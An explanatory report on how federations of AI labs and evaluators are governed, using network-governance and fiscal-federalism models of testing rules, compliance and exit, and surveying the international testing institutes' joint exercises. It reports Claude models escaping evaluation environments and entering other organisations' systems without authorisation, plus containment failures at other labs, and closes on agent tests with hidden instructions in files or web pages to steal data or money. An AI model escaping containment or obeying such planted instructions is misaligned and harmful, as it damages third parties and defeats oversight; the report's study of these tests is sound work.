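# Central control and local autonomy in federations of AI evaluators and AI labs

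## What are federations of AI evaluators and labs, and who is in them?

A federation of AI evaluators and labs is a group of organisations that accept some common rules, or a common body, but remain legally separate and free to leave. A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An evaluator is a separate organisation that tests these models or a lab's safety practices. Some evaluators are government institutes and others are nonprofits. Several such federations have formed since 2023, and all have the same problem, which is that members want someone to check that the others are being careful but are much less willing to take orders themselves.

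The centre of a federation is the body or leading member that acts for all its members. Local autonomy is a member's power to decide a matter without the centre's consent. Common oversight means that someone other than the member checks whether it follows shared rules. Most disputes inside these groups are about how much autonomy members must give up to get useful oversight.

Separate ownership distinguishes a federation from a merger. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008), a much-cited article on how groups of organisations run themselves, covers only groups of three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal alongside their own. It excludes joint ventures and equity alliances. An owner can order a subsidiary to run a test, but the centre of a federation has to persuade its members or rely on what they agreed in advance.

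A regulator gets its power from law, and companies cannot withdraw from its authority. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to create one. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly to operate in the country. Those that did not comply would face "significant penalties".

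The weakest federations are loose forums and pledges, which have no common body and no rules precise enough to break. King Charles III launched one, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, on 4 December 2026 at a reception for executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which is so general that it is hard to say what would breach it.

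### Evaluations and access

In a typical evaluation, researchers give an AI system questions or staged situations and analyse how it responds. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it can hack or help with dangerous biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and still others examine the company's safety procedures. A lab that finds a dangerous skill can train the model to refuse certain requests, test it again, and postpone the release if the fix fails.

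Labs run evaluations in-house, but outsiders can add to them. The Frontier Model Forum, the big labs' own joint body, says in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that outside evaluators can confirm a lab's internal tests, bring their own methods, and supply extra capacity. But the science of evaluation is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from testing one model to testing a system of several agents. If a federation wants a common pass mark, its members can therefore reasonably dispute what the mark measures.

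Labs can also decline to have their models tested. Evaluators need a lab's permission, called pre-release access, to test a model before the public can use it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, and the institute had no remedy despite its government backing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls the refusal a first for a major model and an illustration of the limits of a voluntary system.

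Private evaluators are in a weaker position. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and that their staff may hold shares in a lab or hope to work at one. Refusing the labs' money does not fully solve this. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the prospect of future access also gives labs influence, since an evaluator who writes a harsh assessment may never be invited back.

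### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, and Fladgate records that Google confirmed containment failures. These are cases of spillover, the benefit or harm that one organisation's choice brings to others, because the owners of the affected systems had no say in how carefully a lab set up its test. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the labs, and coordination between governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind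 endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that labs already have good reasons to move at a safe pace.

### The federations in December 2026

Six groups fit or nearly fit the definition, and governments run two of them. One is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's present name in December 2025. The other is the AI Consortium of NIST, the US standards agency, which widened its scope and called for new members in May 2026.

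Companies have built or promised three federations. The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, and by July 2026 xAI was the only major lab outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027 and model it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms, according to a report relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike FINRA, the new authority would not work under government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed the joint effort on the record, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The third is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a short document of voluntary commitments that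 President Trump signed with six companies.

Independent evaluators have one group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's invitation to its public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a "collaborative network" of organisations working in the public interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve members and is sceptical of how independent they are.

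| Federation | Members | What the centre may do | Who pays | Can it compel a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Coordinate work on test methods (the UK's role) and publish best practice | Each government funds its own institute | No |
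| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations at its founding, including labs and evaluators | Vet applicants, run six task groups, clear members' articles about the consortium | NIST runs it; members contribute expertise, products, data or models | Only on the terms of a research contract |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Publish briefs, technical reports and comments on draft rules | The member companies | No |
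| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors | Not announced | The founders have not set out its powers |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | A government task force agrees deadlines with the companies | Each company hires its own auditor | No |
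| AI Evaluator Forum | Twelve research organisations, METR and Transluce among them | Publish minimum conditions for independent evaluations | Charitable foundations support many of the members | No known penalties |

The right-hand column is nearly empty, and the one contract in it has little to do with whether models are safe. Members of the NIST consortium sign a research agreement, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* reproduces the only approved statement a member may make publicly about its participation. That statement includes the disclaimer that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The agency can therefore discipline a lab for an unauthorised announcement about the consortium, but the arrangement does not cover the quality of the lab's models.

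The accord falls between a pledge and a federation. In September it looked much like a pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It contains no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it does not specify who chooses the external auditors or what standards they apply. It moved closer to a federation on 3 December, when the companies met a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and accepted the dates listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have held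 a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

For that last deadline, each signatory has promised only an "internal" standard, so the six companies are free to write six different ones. A minimum standard usually means a common rule that every member must meet and any member may exceed.

### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis sort networks by who governs them. Under shared governance, the members govern the network together, on a more or less equal footing and with no separate office. In the lead-organisation form, one member makes the major decisions and coordinates the rest, as a hospital might for the clinics around it. The third form is the network administrative organisation, a separate body whose only job is to run the network. It may be one person or a full office with a director, staff and a board, and either the members or a government may set it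 up. Provan and Kenis argue that four conditions make one form more likely to work than another.

| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most members trust most others | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Thin among members, concentrated on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Administrative organisation | Moderate; members jointly monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

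Numbers matter because everyone has to deal with everyone. Among *n* members there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 15 for six members, 66 for twelve and 39,060 for 280. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, though a group with dense trust can probably manage more. Skills matter because some jobs, such as monitoring quality or settling conflicts, may be beyond any individual member. Agreement on goals is a separate matter from similarity: organisations that resemble each other may be rivals, and rivals are reluctant to share information. (That describes the labs rather well.)

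This framework is more useful for describing networks than for making predictions about them. Its two authors present their claims as propositions, drawn from earlier literature and their own observation of networks. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of the empirical work that cites them, found that researchers had widely adopted the terms but concluded that the theory still needed development and testing.

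The government network lies somewhere between shared governance and a lead organisation. It has ten members on five continents, more than Provan and Kenis recommend for shared governance, and the UK became its coordinator in December 2025. Provan and Kenis expect this kind of drift towards a lead organisation, because enthusiasm fades, a few members end up doing most of the work, and control moves towards them. If the drift continues, the other members lose commitment and the leader's own needs take over. The UK government describes the coordinator as "helping shape" joint work, which is still a long way from dominating it.

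The NIST consortium probably fits the lead-organisation form best, although it has far more members than that form suits. NIST signs a separate agreement with each participant, and Provan and Kenis treat such one-to-one ties as the basis of the form. Members need not trust each other much, which helps when they include both Anthropic and Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI models. One could also call NIST a government-run administrative body, since it is hardly a peer of the companies it convenes.

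The AI Evaluator Forum looks like shared governance with one prominent member, the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce hosted the launch, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the group. Twelve members is on the high side for shared governance, but these organisations want similar things from the labs and know each other well, which probably makes them easy to organise. Bak-Coleman criticises these close ties, pointing to names that recur across the members' boards and to shared sources of philanthropic money. In Provan and Kenis's terms, a network needs legitimacy with outsiders as well as among its own members, and the ties between the evaluators make their independence harder to believe in.

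Formally, the accord's six signatories govern themselves jointly, since they agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Six is few enough for this to work, but companies racing to build the same product have little trust in one another. In practice, the dates came out of a meeting with Clayton's task force. If the task force keeps setting the calendar, the accord will have acquired an administrative organisation that belongs to the government.

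The Frontier Model Forum already has a separate body to run it, and the planned Standards Authority would have a stronger one. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the Authority's founders have approached candidates for chief executive and are considering whether it should assess models itself. Three members could in theory manage without a separate body, but testing frontier models and certifying auditors takes specialists, and no lab would want a rival's employees doing it. A separate body also calls for moderately high agreement on goals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have that among themselves, but Meta thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products. The founders may therefore have to choose between a small body whose members agree and a larger one whose members dispute whether it should exist.

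## When does a common rule beat local choice, and when will members keep to it?

Whether the labs would do better with a common standards body depends on how much one lab's carelessness hurts the others and how different the labs are. Economists developed a standard way of weighing these two factors to decide what a national government should run and what it should leave to towns and states. Getting members to obey is a separate problem, because a rule that benefits the group can still make one member worse off, and even a member that gains from the rule may gain more by quietly breaking it.

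### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem, published in 1972, concerns services, such as street lighting, that benefit only the district that pays for them and that a central government cannot provide more cheaply than a local one. For such a service, letting each district choose the level that suits it best is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, and better if the districts want different amounts. In *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, Wallis and Oates attribute this gain to tailoring services to local tastes, since smaller groups tend to have more similar tastes and central decisions tend to be fairly uniform.

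This is almost true by definition, because the conditions rule out any advantage a centre might have. Local choice can do worse when benefits spill over. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, give the example of people who visit parks in the next town. A town that counts only its own residents will provide too few parks. They also describe a model by Besley and Coate in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* shows exceptions, in which larger spillovers narrow the gap between the two systems because people also enjoy more of what their neighbours provide.

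In theory, a centre that knew what every district wanted, and cared about all of them, could set a different level for each and never do worse than local choice. The case for autonomy therefore rests on centres lacking this information or having the wrong motives. Both are plausible for AI. A standards body doesn't know how much a month's delay would hurt a lab, and the lab has good reasons not to tell it.

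### Three labs and a testing rule

Suppose several labs each decide how many weeks to test a new model before releasing it. A lab values its own testing at *b* per week, because it would like to find faults before its customers do. Testing for *x* weeks costs *x*²/2, so each extra week of delay hurts more than the one before. Every week also gives the other labs, taken together, a benefit of *s*. (They suffer fewer break-ins, scandals and hasty laws.) A lab's payoff is

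*bx* − *x*²/2 + the spillovers from other labs' testing

A lab that considers only itself keeps testing until another week would bring it no net benefit, which happens at *x* = *b*. The group also counts the spillover, so its ideal for that lab is *x* = *b* + *s*. If the lab tests for more or fewer weeks than this ideal, the group loses half the square of the difference.

Under local choice every lab stops *s* weeks short, so *n* labs together lose *ns*²/2. If all labs must test for the same number of weeks, the best number is the average *b* plus *s*. Each lab then misses its own ideal by the distance between its *b* and the average. Those losses add up to *nσ*²/2, where *σ* is the standard deviation of *b*. The common rule therefore beats local choice only if *s* is greater than *σ*.

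Take three labs, A, B and C, whose values of *b* are 2, 4 and 6. The standard deviation is about 1.63.

| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.63 | *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weeks for A, B and C | 3, 5, 7 | 3.6, 5.6, 7.6 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Loss under local choice | 1.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Loss under the best common rule | 4 (5 weeks) | 4 (5.6 weeks) | 4 (7 weeks) |
| Loss under the best minimum standard | 1 (3 weeks) | 2.3 (4.6 weeks) | 4 (7 weeks) |

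The best minimum standard never does worse than local choice or the best common rule. A very low minimum requires no lab to change anything, so it has the same effect as local choice. A minimum set at the best common rule makes the less careful labs do exactly what that rule would require, but lets a lab that wants to test for longer get closer to its ideal. At *s* = 1, a minimum of 3 weeks makes A test for its ideal time and doesn't affect B and C. At *s* = 3, the best minimum is 7 weeks, which is longer than even C would choose, so it has the same effect as the common rule.

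The centre has to choose the minimum well. At *s* = 1, a minimum of 7 weeks would lose 10, far more than having no rule. The argument also assumes that testing helps the other labs. The tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems harmed others instead, and the group would want limits or containment rules for tests like those.

The economics paper *Tobin Meets Oates* gives another reason for minimum standards. It assumes that people care about how much of a service others receive as well as how much they get themselves. Over a relevant range of such preferences, a central minimum that local governments can add to is more efficient than any other system it compares.

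Much of the disagreement between the labs is about the size of *s*. Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs already have good reasons to move at a safe pace, which amounts to claiming that *b* is high and *s* is fairly small, but both are hard to measure.

### Why a lab might refuse a good rule

At *s* = 3 the common rule is much better for the group, but A would be right to vote against it. The payoffs below assume that each lab's spillover divides equally between the other two.

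| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice (2, 4 and 6 weeks) | 17 | 20 | 27 | 64 |
| Everyone tests for 7 weeks | 10.5 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 73.5 |
| A leaves, B and C stay at 7 weeks | 23 | 17 | 31 | 71 |

The rule raises the total by 9.5 but leaves A 6.5 worse off. A would do even better by leaving than it did under local choice, because it could go back to 2 weeks and still benefit from the longer tests at B and C. Leaving would bring it 23, so the others would need to pay it 12.5 to stay. They would still gain from doing so, because A's five extra weeks are worth 15 to them. More generally, the others gain from paying a lab to comply as long as the rule requires less than 2*s* weeks more than the lab would choose for itself.

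C would have to pay at least 8 of the 12.5, because an even split would leave B with 18.25, less than the 20 it had before there was any rule. If C refused, the agreement would probably collapse, because B gets only 17 from the seven-week rule once A leaves, and no common rule for just B and C would bring B back to 20.

Agrawal and colleagues describe matching grants, a neater solution available to national governments. The centre tops up local spending at a rate that reflects the size of the spillover. In the example, it would pay each lab 3 for every week of testing. The labs would then choose the ideal 5, 7 and 9 weeks, and the centre wouldn't need to know any lab's *b*. The grants would cost 63, or 21 per lab in equal dues, and A would end up with 15.5, only 1.5 less than under local choice. But a federation can't tax a lab that has left, and A would get 26 by leaving if B and C somehow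 kept the scheme going without it.

In some models, communities pay each other voluntarily and need no centre. Agrawal and colleagues think these models may be idiosyncratic exceptions. In the best-known one, communities pay to prevent unwanted migration between them, which has no obvious equivalent among labs.

### When obedience pays

A lab that gains from a rule can still be tempted to cheat. Let *g* be its one-time gain from cheating while the others comply. Let *L* be what it loses in every later period, once the others respond by abandoning the rule. And let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. A loss of *L* in every future period is worth *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) today, which equals *δL*/(1 − *δ*). The lab complies if this is at least as large as *g*, and rearranging gives

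*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

At *s* = 3, B would gain 4.5 by dropping from 7 weeks to 4, then lose 4.5 per period after the rule collapsed, so it complies if *δ* is at least 0.5. C would gain only 0.5 and then lose 11.5 per period, so it complies if *δ* is at least about 0.04. A would gain 12.5 from cheating and then be 6.5 better off per period without the rule, so it never complies unless somebody pays it.

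*δ* depends on how likely a lab thinks the federation is to last, as well as on the lab's patience. If a lab sees an even chance that the federation won't exist next period, its *δ* can't be above 0.5, the value at which B may stop keeping to the rule. A lab that expects the next model to decide the race has a *δ* close to zero, and it will probably cheat on any rule that puts it at a disadvantage.

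Repetition does reduce the payment needed to keep A. Suppose the others pay A only after it has done its testing, and stop for good if it cheats. A then has something to lose by cheating, so the payment it needs falls from 12.5 to 12.5 − 6*δ*, which is 7.1 at *δ* = 0.9. But paying A also gives the others more reason to cheat. If C covers the whole 7.1, its own threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.63, because cheating would now save it the payment as well as the testing. At *δ* = 0.9 all three would still comply, but by a smaller margin.

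Differences between the labs explain only part of this. In *Federalisms*, the political scientist Jenna Bednar (1997) argues that selfish preferences are enough to make a federation unstable, even when all members share the same ones. If all three labs here had B's value of 4, they would all gain from a seven-week rule, but each would still need a *δ* of 0.5 to resist cheating on it. Bednar finds that full compliance is possible if everyone can see what the others have done and knows what the union is worth to each member, but these conditions are hard to meet.

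Large groups find it only somewhat harder than small ones to keep a rule. If each member pays 1 into a pot, the pot doubles, and everyone takes an equal share, three members need a *δ* of 0.25 to keep paying and twelve need 0.45. The threshold never goes above 0.5, however many join. The more serious problem in a large group is monitoring every member.

### When breaches are hard to see

The condition above assumes that the others notice every breach. If they notice each breach only with probability *p*, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *pL*). If they notice one breach in ten, B's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and C's from 0.04 to 0.30.

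That still leaves out false alarms. In the model of Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, members see only a noisy signal of how much shirking is going on overall, and they all punish each other when it crosses a threshold. A tiny breach hardly moves the signal, so it hardly raises the chance of punishment, but it saves the member something at once. Every member therefore holds back a little. In the simplest version the amount is

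*x* = *m*(1 − *α*)/(*NδQ*)

where *x* is the share of its contribution that each member withholds, *α* is what a member gets back from each unit it contributes, *N* is the number of members and *Q* is the severity of the punishment. The noise ranges from −*m* to *m*. Tougher penalties and more patience reduce shirking, and more noise increases it, but it never reaches zero. With three members, an *α* of 0.7, a *δ* of 0.9, a punishment of 2 and noise between −1 and 1, each member withholds one-eighteenth. (Bednar's worked example gives one-ninth, because it enters *m* as 2 instead of 1.)

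*Is Full Compliance Possible?* (Bednar 2006) extends the argument to a wider class of cases and points out that it fits the evidence better than the standard theory does. People in experiments often cooperate a good deal but rarely stop shirking altogether. But the result depends on small breaches being hard to see. If the signal of a breach rose in proportion to its size, a harsh enough penalty could secure full compliance.

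Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show that patience and monitoring have to be considered together, so patient members may not be able to manage with poor monitoring. They derive a limit on how strong players' incentives can be that depends on how much players discount the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary.

Anyone can check an AI model's release date, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether seven weeks of tests were thorough or a formality. A rule that counts weeks would be easy to enforce but also easy to satisfy without doing much. A rule about thoroughness would be more useful, but small breaches would be hard to detect, and Bednar expects members to hold back in that situation. In the formula, doubling *p* helps as much as doubling *L*, but raising *p* by giving outside evaluators access may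 be the better choice because it can also reduce false alarms.

The other doubtful assumption is that all members know each other's payoffs. B will keep to the seven-week rule without payment if it is patient enough. But if reluctant labs are paid to comply, B has an incentive to pretend it is as reluctant as A. The centre can't easily check, since the cost of a delay depends on product plans and contracts that labs keep secret. Even the lab may not know this cost, especially if a rival might release something first. Transfers that look affordable could therefore become much more expensive once several members ask for them.

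### The right to leave

Bednar's work on exit options gives a reason to think that the right to leave can hurt members. A member decides whether to stay when things are going well, and again when a punishment is about to start and everyone expects to do worse for the next few periods.

Suppose a well-run federation is worth 10 to each member, but only 6 at the moment when a punishment begins. Softer penalties could raise that 6 to at most 7. If members could get 5 by leaving, nothing changes, because they would rather accept the punishment. If they could get 6.5, the federation has to soften its penalties to keep them. Members then shirk more, and all end up worse off even though nobody leaves. If they could get 8, the federation can't survive, even though each member would prefer a well-run one. Being able to leave makes members better off only if leaving is worth more than 10.

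Bednar concludes that governments which expect to gain from a union should voluntarily arrange to lose as much as possible if they leave. That is a lot to ask of a lab, particularly one that suspects the centre of favouring its rivals. A charter can partly address this with limited opt-outs and careful voting rules. If customers, insurers or governments require membership, a member will also lose a lot by leaving, whatever the charter's terms.

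### Abuses by the centre and by the members

Bednar's work on federal governments describes three kinds of abuse. The centre encroaches when it takes over decisions that the agreement left to members. Members shirk when they fail to do their share, and they shift burdens when they make other members bear what they should bear themselves. In *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government*, Bednar (2002) recounts how James Madison blamed the failings of the early United States on shirking and burden-shifting by the states. He wanted a much stronger national government to stop them, which raised the question of how to control that government.

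All three could happen among the labs. A lab that runs only token tests is shirking. A lab that gets the centre to require tests it already does, but its rivals don't, is shifting burdens. In the example with *s* = 3, C would like a rule of 9 weeks, because it values testing highly and benefits when others do more of it. If C gained control of the centre and imposed this, its payoff would rise from 38.5 under the seven-week rule to 40.5, while B's would fall from 24.5 to 22.5 and A's from 10.5 to 4.5. The group's total would fall by 6 to 67.5, but this is still above the 64 of local choice, so C could truthfully say its rule was better than none.

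A centre can also encroach on its members' work without anybody capturing it. In *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, Bednar considers officials who keep their jobs only if results pass some threshold. Suppose an official usually scores 7 at their own task and 4 at somebody else's, but voters demand 8. If results on the other task are much less predictable, the official may prefer to take it on because a lucky result could reach 8. Sharing responsibility also helps them claim credit for what others achieved. The head of a new AI standards body might face similar pressure if its funders wanted quick, visible results. They might take over headline-making model tests that existing evaluators do better, and neglect duller work such as defining what counts as an incident.

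In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) explain that a centre that is too strong can overawe its members, while one that is too weak invites free-riding until the system falls apart. Reducing either danger increases the other. For example, money and investigators that help a standards body catch shirkers would also help it bully members.

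De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005) argue in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that a federation survives only if its rules are self-enforcing, meaning that both the centre and the members find it worthwhile to keep to them. Whether they do depends on the benefits the centre provides, the penalties it can impose and what members would lose by leaving. A written agreement helps members act together. If the centre oversteps its powers against one lab, the others may disagree about whether it did anything wrong, and the centre can easily ignore a lone protest. With a clear charter, all the members know the limits of the centre's powers, and the centre knows that it will face all of them if it exceeds those limits. Precise limits on the centre are therefore useful even where no court would enforce them.

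### Weak centres, several centres and small penalties

In practice, the centre of a federation is more likely to be too weak than too strong. *Organizations and meta-organizations* (Ahrne and Brunsson, 2005) uses the term "meta-organization" for a body whose members are organisations, and argues that it works differently from a body of individuals. An employer has authority over its staff and can usually replace someone who quits. A federation of organisations often competes with its own members for authority, autonomy and even identity. A lab already has managers, lawyers and safety researchers, and may see no reason to let a small secretariat overrule them. A lab is also hard to replace. A federation that expelled Google would lose a large part of what it was set up to oversee, and everyone involved would know this before any dispute began.

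Some of these bodies are much stronger than others, and Roux's *The role of the secretariat in effective meta-organizations* suggests that studying their secretariats would help explain why. A secretariat can raise *p* by gathering information that rivals won't give each other directly, but it has little effect on *L* unless members agree in advance on what happens to a member that cheats.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom was less convinced that a federation needs a strong centre. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), argues for polycentric governance, in which several bodies make decisions independently and their responsibilities may overlap. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them. In laboratory experiments, people took less from a shared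 resource and earned more in total when they could talk to each other, though standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement changes nothing.

If several bodies check the labs, no single one has to be trustworthy or powerful enough to do everything. A lab that won over its auditor might still fail a government test, and an institute that overstepped its role would have less power to do harm. But labs may have to repeat similar tests and may look for the most lenient evaluator, and each body may assume that another is covering a particular risk. Ostrom's evidence applies only partly to labs, because farmers who share a canal can often see how much water their neighbours take, while a lab can't watch a rival's unreleased model.

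Ostrom also found that long-lasting user-run systems tend to have graduated sanctions, which start very low and rise with repeated violations. These address a weakness in the obedience condition above, where the only punishment is to abandon the rule. Bednar (2008), in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, explains that retaliation between governments is too damaging to deter minor breaches and can easily escalate. The labs would have the same problem. If B tests for 6.5 weeks instead of 7, it gains about 1.4 and the others lose 1.5. The group would lose 9.5 in every period if the agreement ended, so a threat to end it over half a week is hard to believe. A fine of 1.5 would remove the temptation if the others were sure to notice the breach. If they caught only one such breach in four, the fine would have to be above 5.5, and a lab fined that much over a false alarm would have good reason to consider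 leaving.

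## What has held the network of government testing institutes together, and what has strained it?

The government network cannot impose fines. It has lasted two years mainly because it requires little of its ten members, who work out together how to test AI models and then each test whichever ones they can access. It came under serious strain in 2026, when the White House asked two American labs to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Britain was coordinating the network at the time, but the network had no say in the decision.

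### From Bletchley Park to San Diego

Governments first agreed to compare test results at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing of frontier*, they would share the outcomes of evaluations "where relevant" and work towards common standards "in due course". Britain and the US went further in April 2024 with an agreement, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), that provided for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and possible staff exchanges. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of governments agreed to create an International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

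The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with the US institute as chair. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement on research, testing, the interpretation of results, and helping more countries take part. Members and several nonprofits also announced more than $11 million for research into the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery, but this didn't give the network a budget of its own.

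The network also had little organisation. Just before the launch, the think tank IAPS published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary in which Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted that the network had no secretariat and no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better understood as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". The British and American institutes arranged the meetings and circulated information at their own governments' expense.

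In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Britain's institute had by then become the AI Security Institute. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego hosted by the US centre. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

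Britain has coordinated the network since then and leads the drafting of common guidance. Neither the British nor the American account of the network's plans mentions any power for the coordinator to settle disagreements, spend other members' money or obtain a model on their behalf.

### Unequal members

The British institute is much richer than the American one. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 put British government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, and the US centre's funding at about $10 million for the year. The British figure covers several years, but Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the access dispute, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. That is $88 million at the same exchange rate, almost nine times the American figure. The British institute has about 100 staff, some of whom turned down multimillion-dollar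 pay packages from AI companies.

Legal powers are distributed quite differently. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, and Adan, Guest and Araujo contrasted its significant regulatory authority with the other members' lack of it. The British institute has no such authority, and its researchers don't learn how the leading models were trained. The US centre also works through voluntary standards, but other parts of the US government have a great deal of power over American labs, as Britain found out in September.

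The members' aims differ too. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The US centre also promises to keep advocating for US interests in the network. British ministers talk more about public trust, and Kenya has added the kinds of fraud and phishing that worry it to the joint tests.

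If the network set binding rules on when a lab may release a model, these differences would probably leave it unable to act. But adopting a common way of reporting tests requires very little of each member, so they can agree on one without first agreeing on what the tests are for.

### The three joint tests

By October 2026 the network had published three joint testing exercises, all from its first year.

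| | First (November 2024) | Second (February 2025) | Third (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cybersecurity | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity |
| Members with a recorded role | The three leaders | All ten | Nine, without the US |
| Subject | General knowledge, languages, invented answers | Harmful answers in different languages; hacking | AI agents that leak data, commit fraud or hack |
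| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Unnamed: two as agents and two as judges for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14 in the language test | 10 | English and eight others |
| Size | Three benchmarks | More than 6,000 translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |

The first exercise was a pilot on a model that anyone could download. The US institute ran the language test, in which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The institutes also found that small differences in method, and in how they optimised the model, could change the results, a useful warning for a group that hoped to compare its members' findings.

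In the second exercise, Singapore ran both models on its own testing platform, Moonshot. Another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the scores. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the AI model's scores differed from the human reviewers' more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In Swahili, results for the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points. Models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

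#### Agents, leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that can use tools such as a file reader or a payment system to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of situation. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the user set a harmless task, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the third, the task was vague or unexpectedly risky, such as posting some tweets, one of which contained a password.

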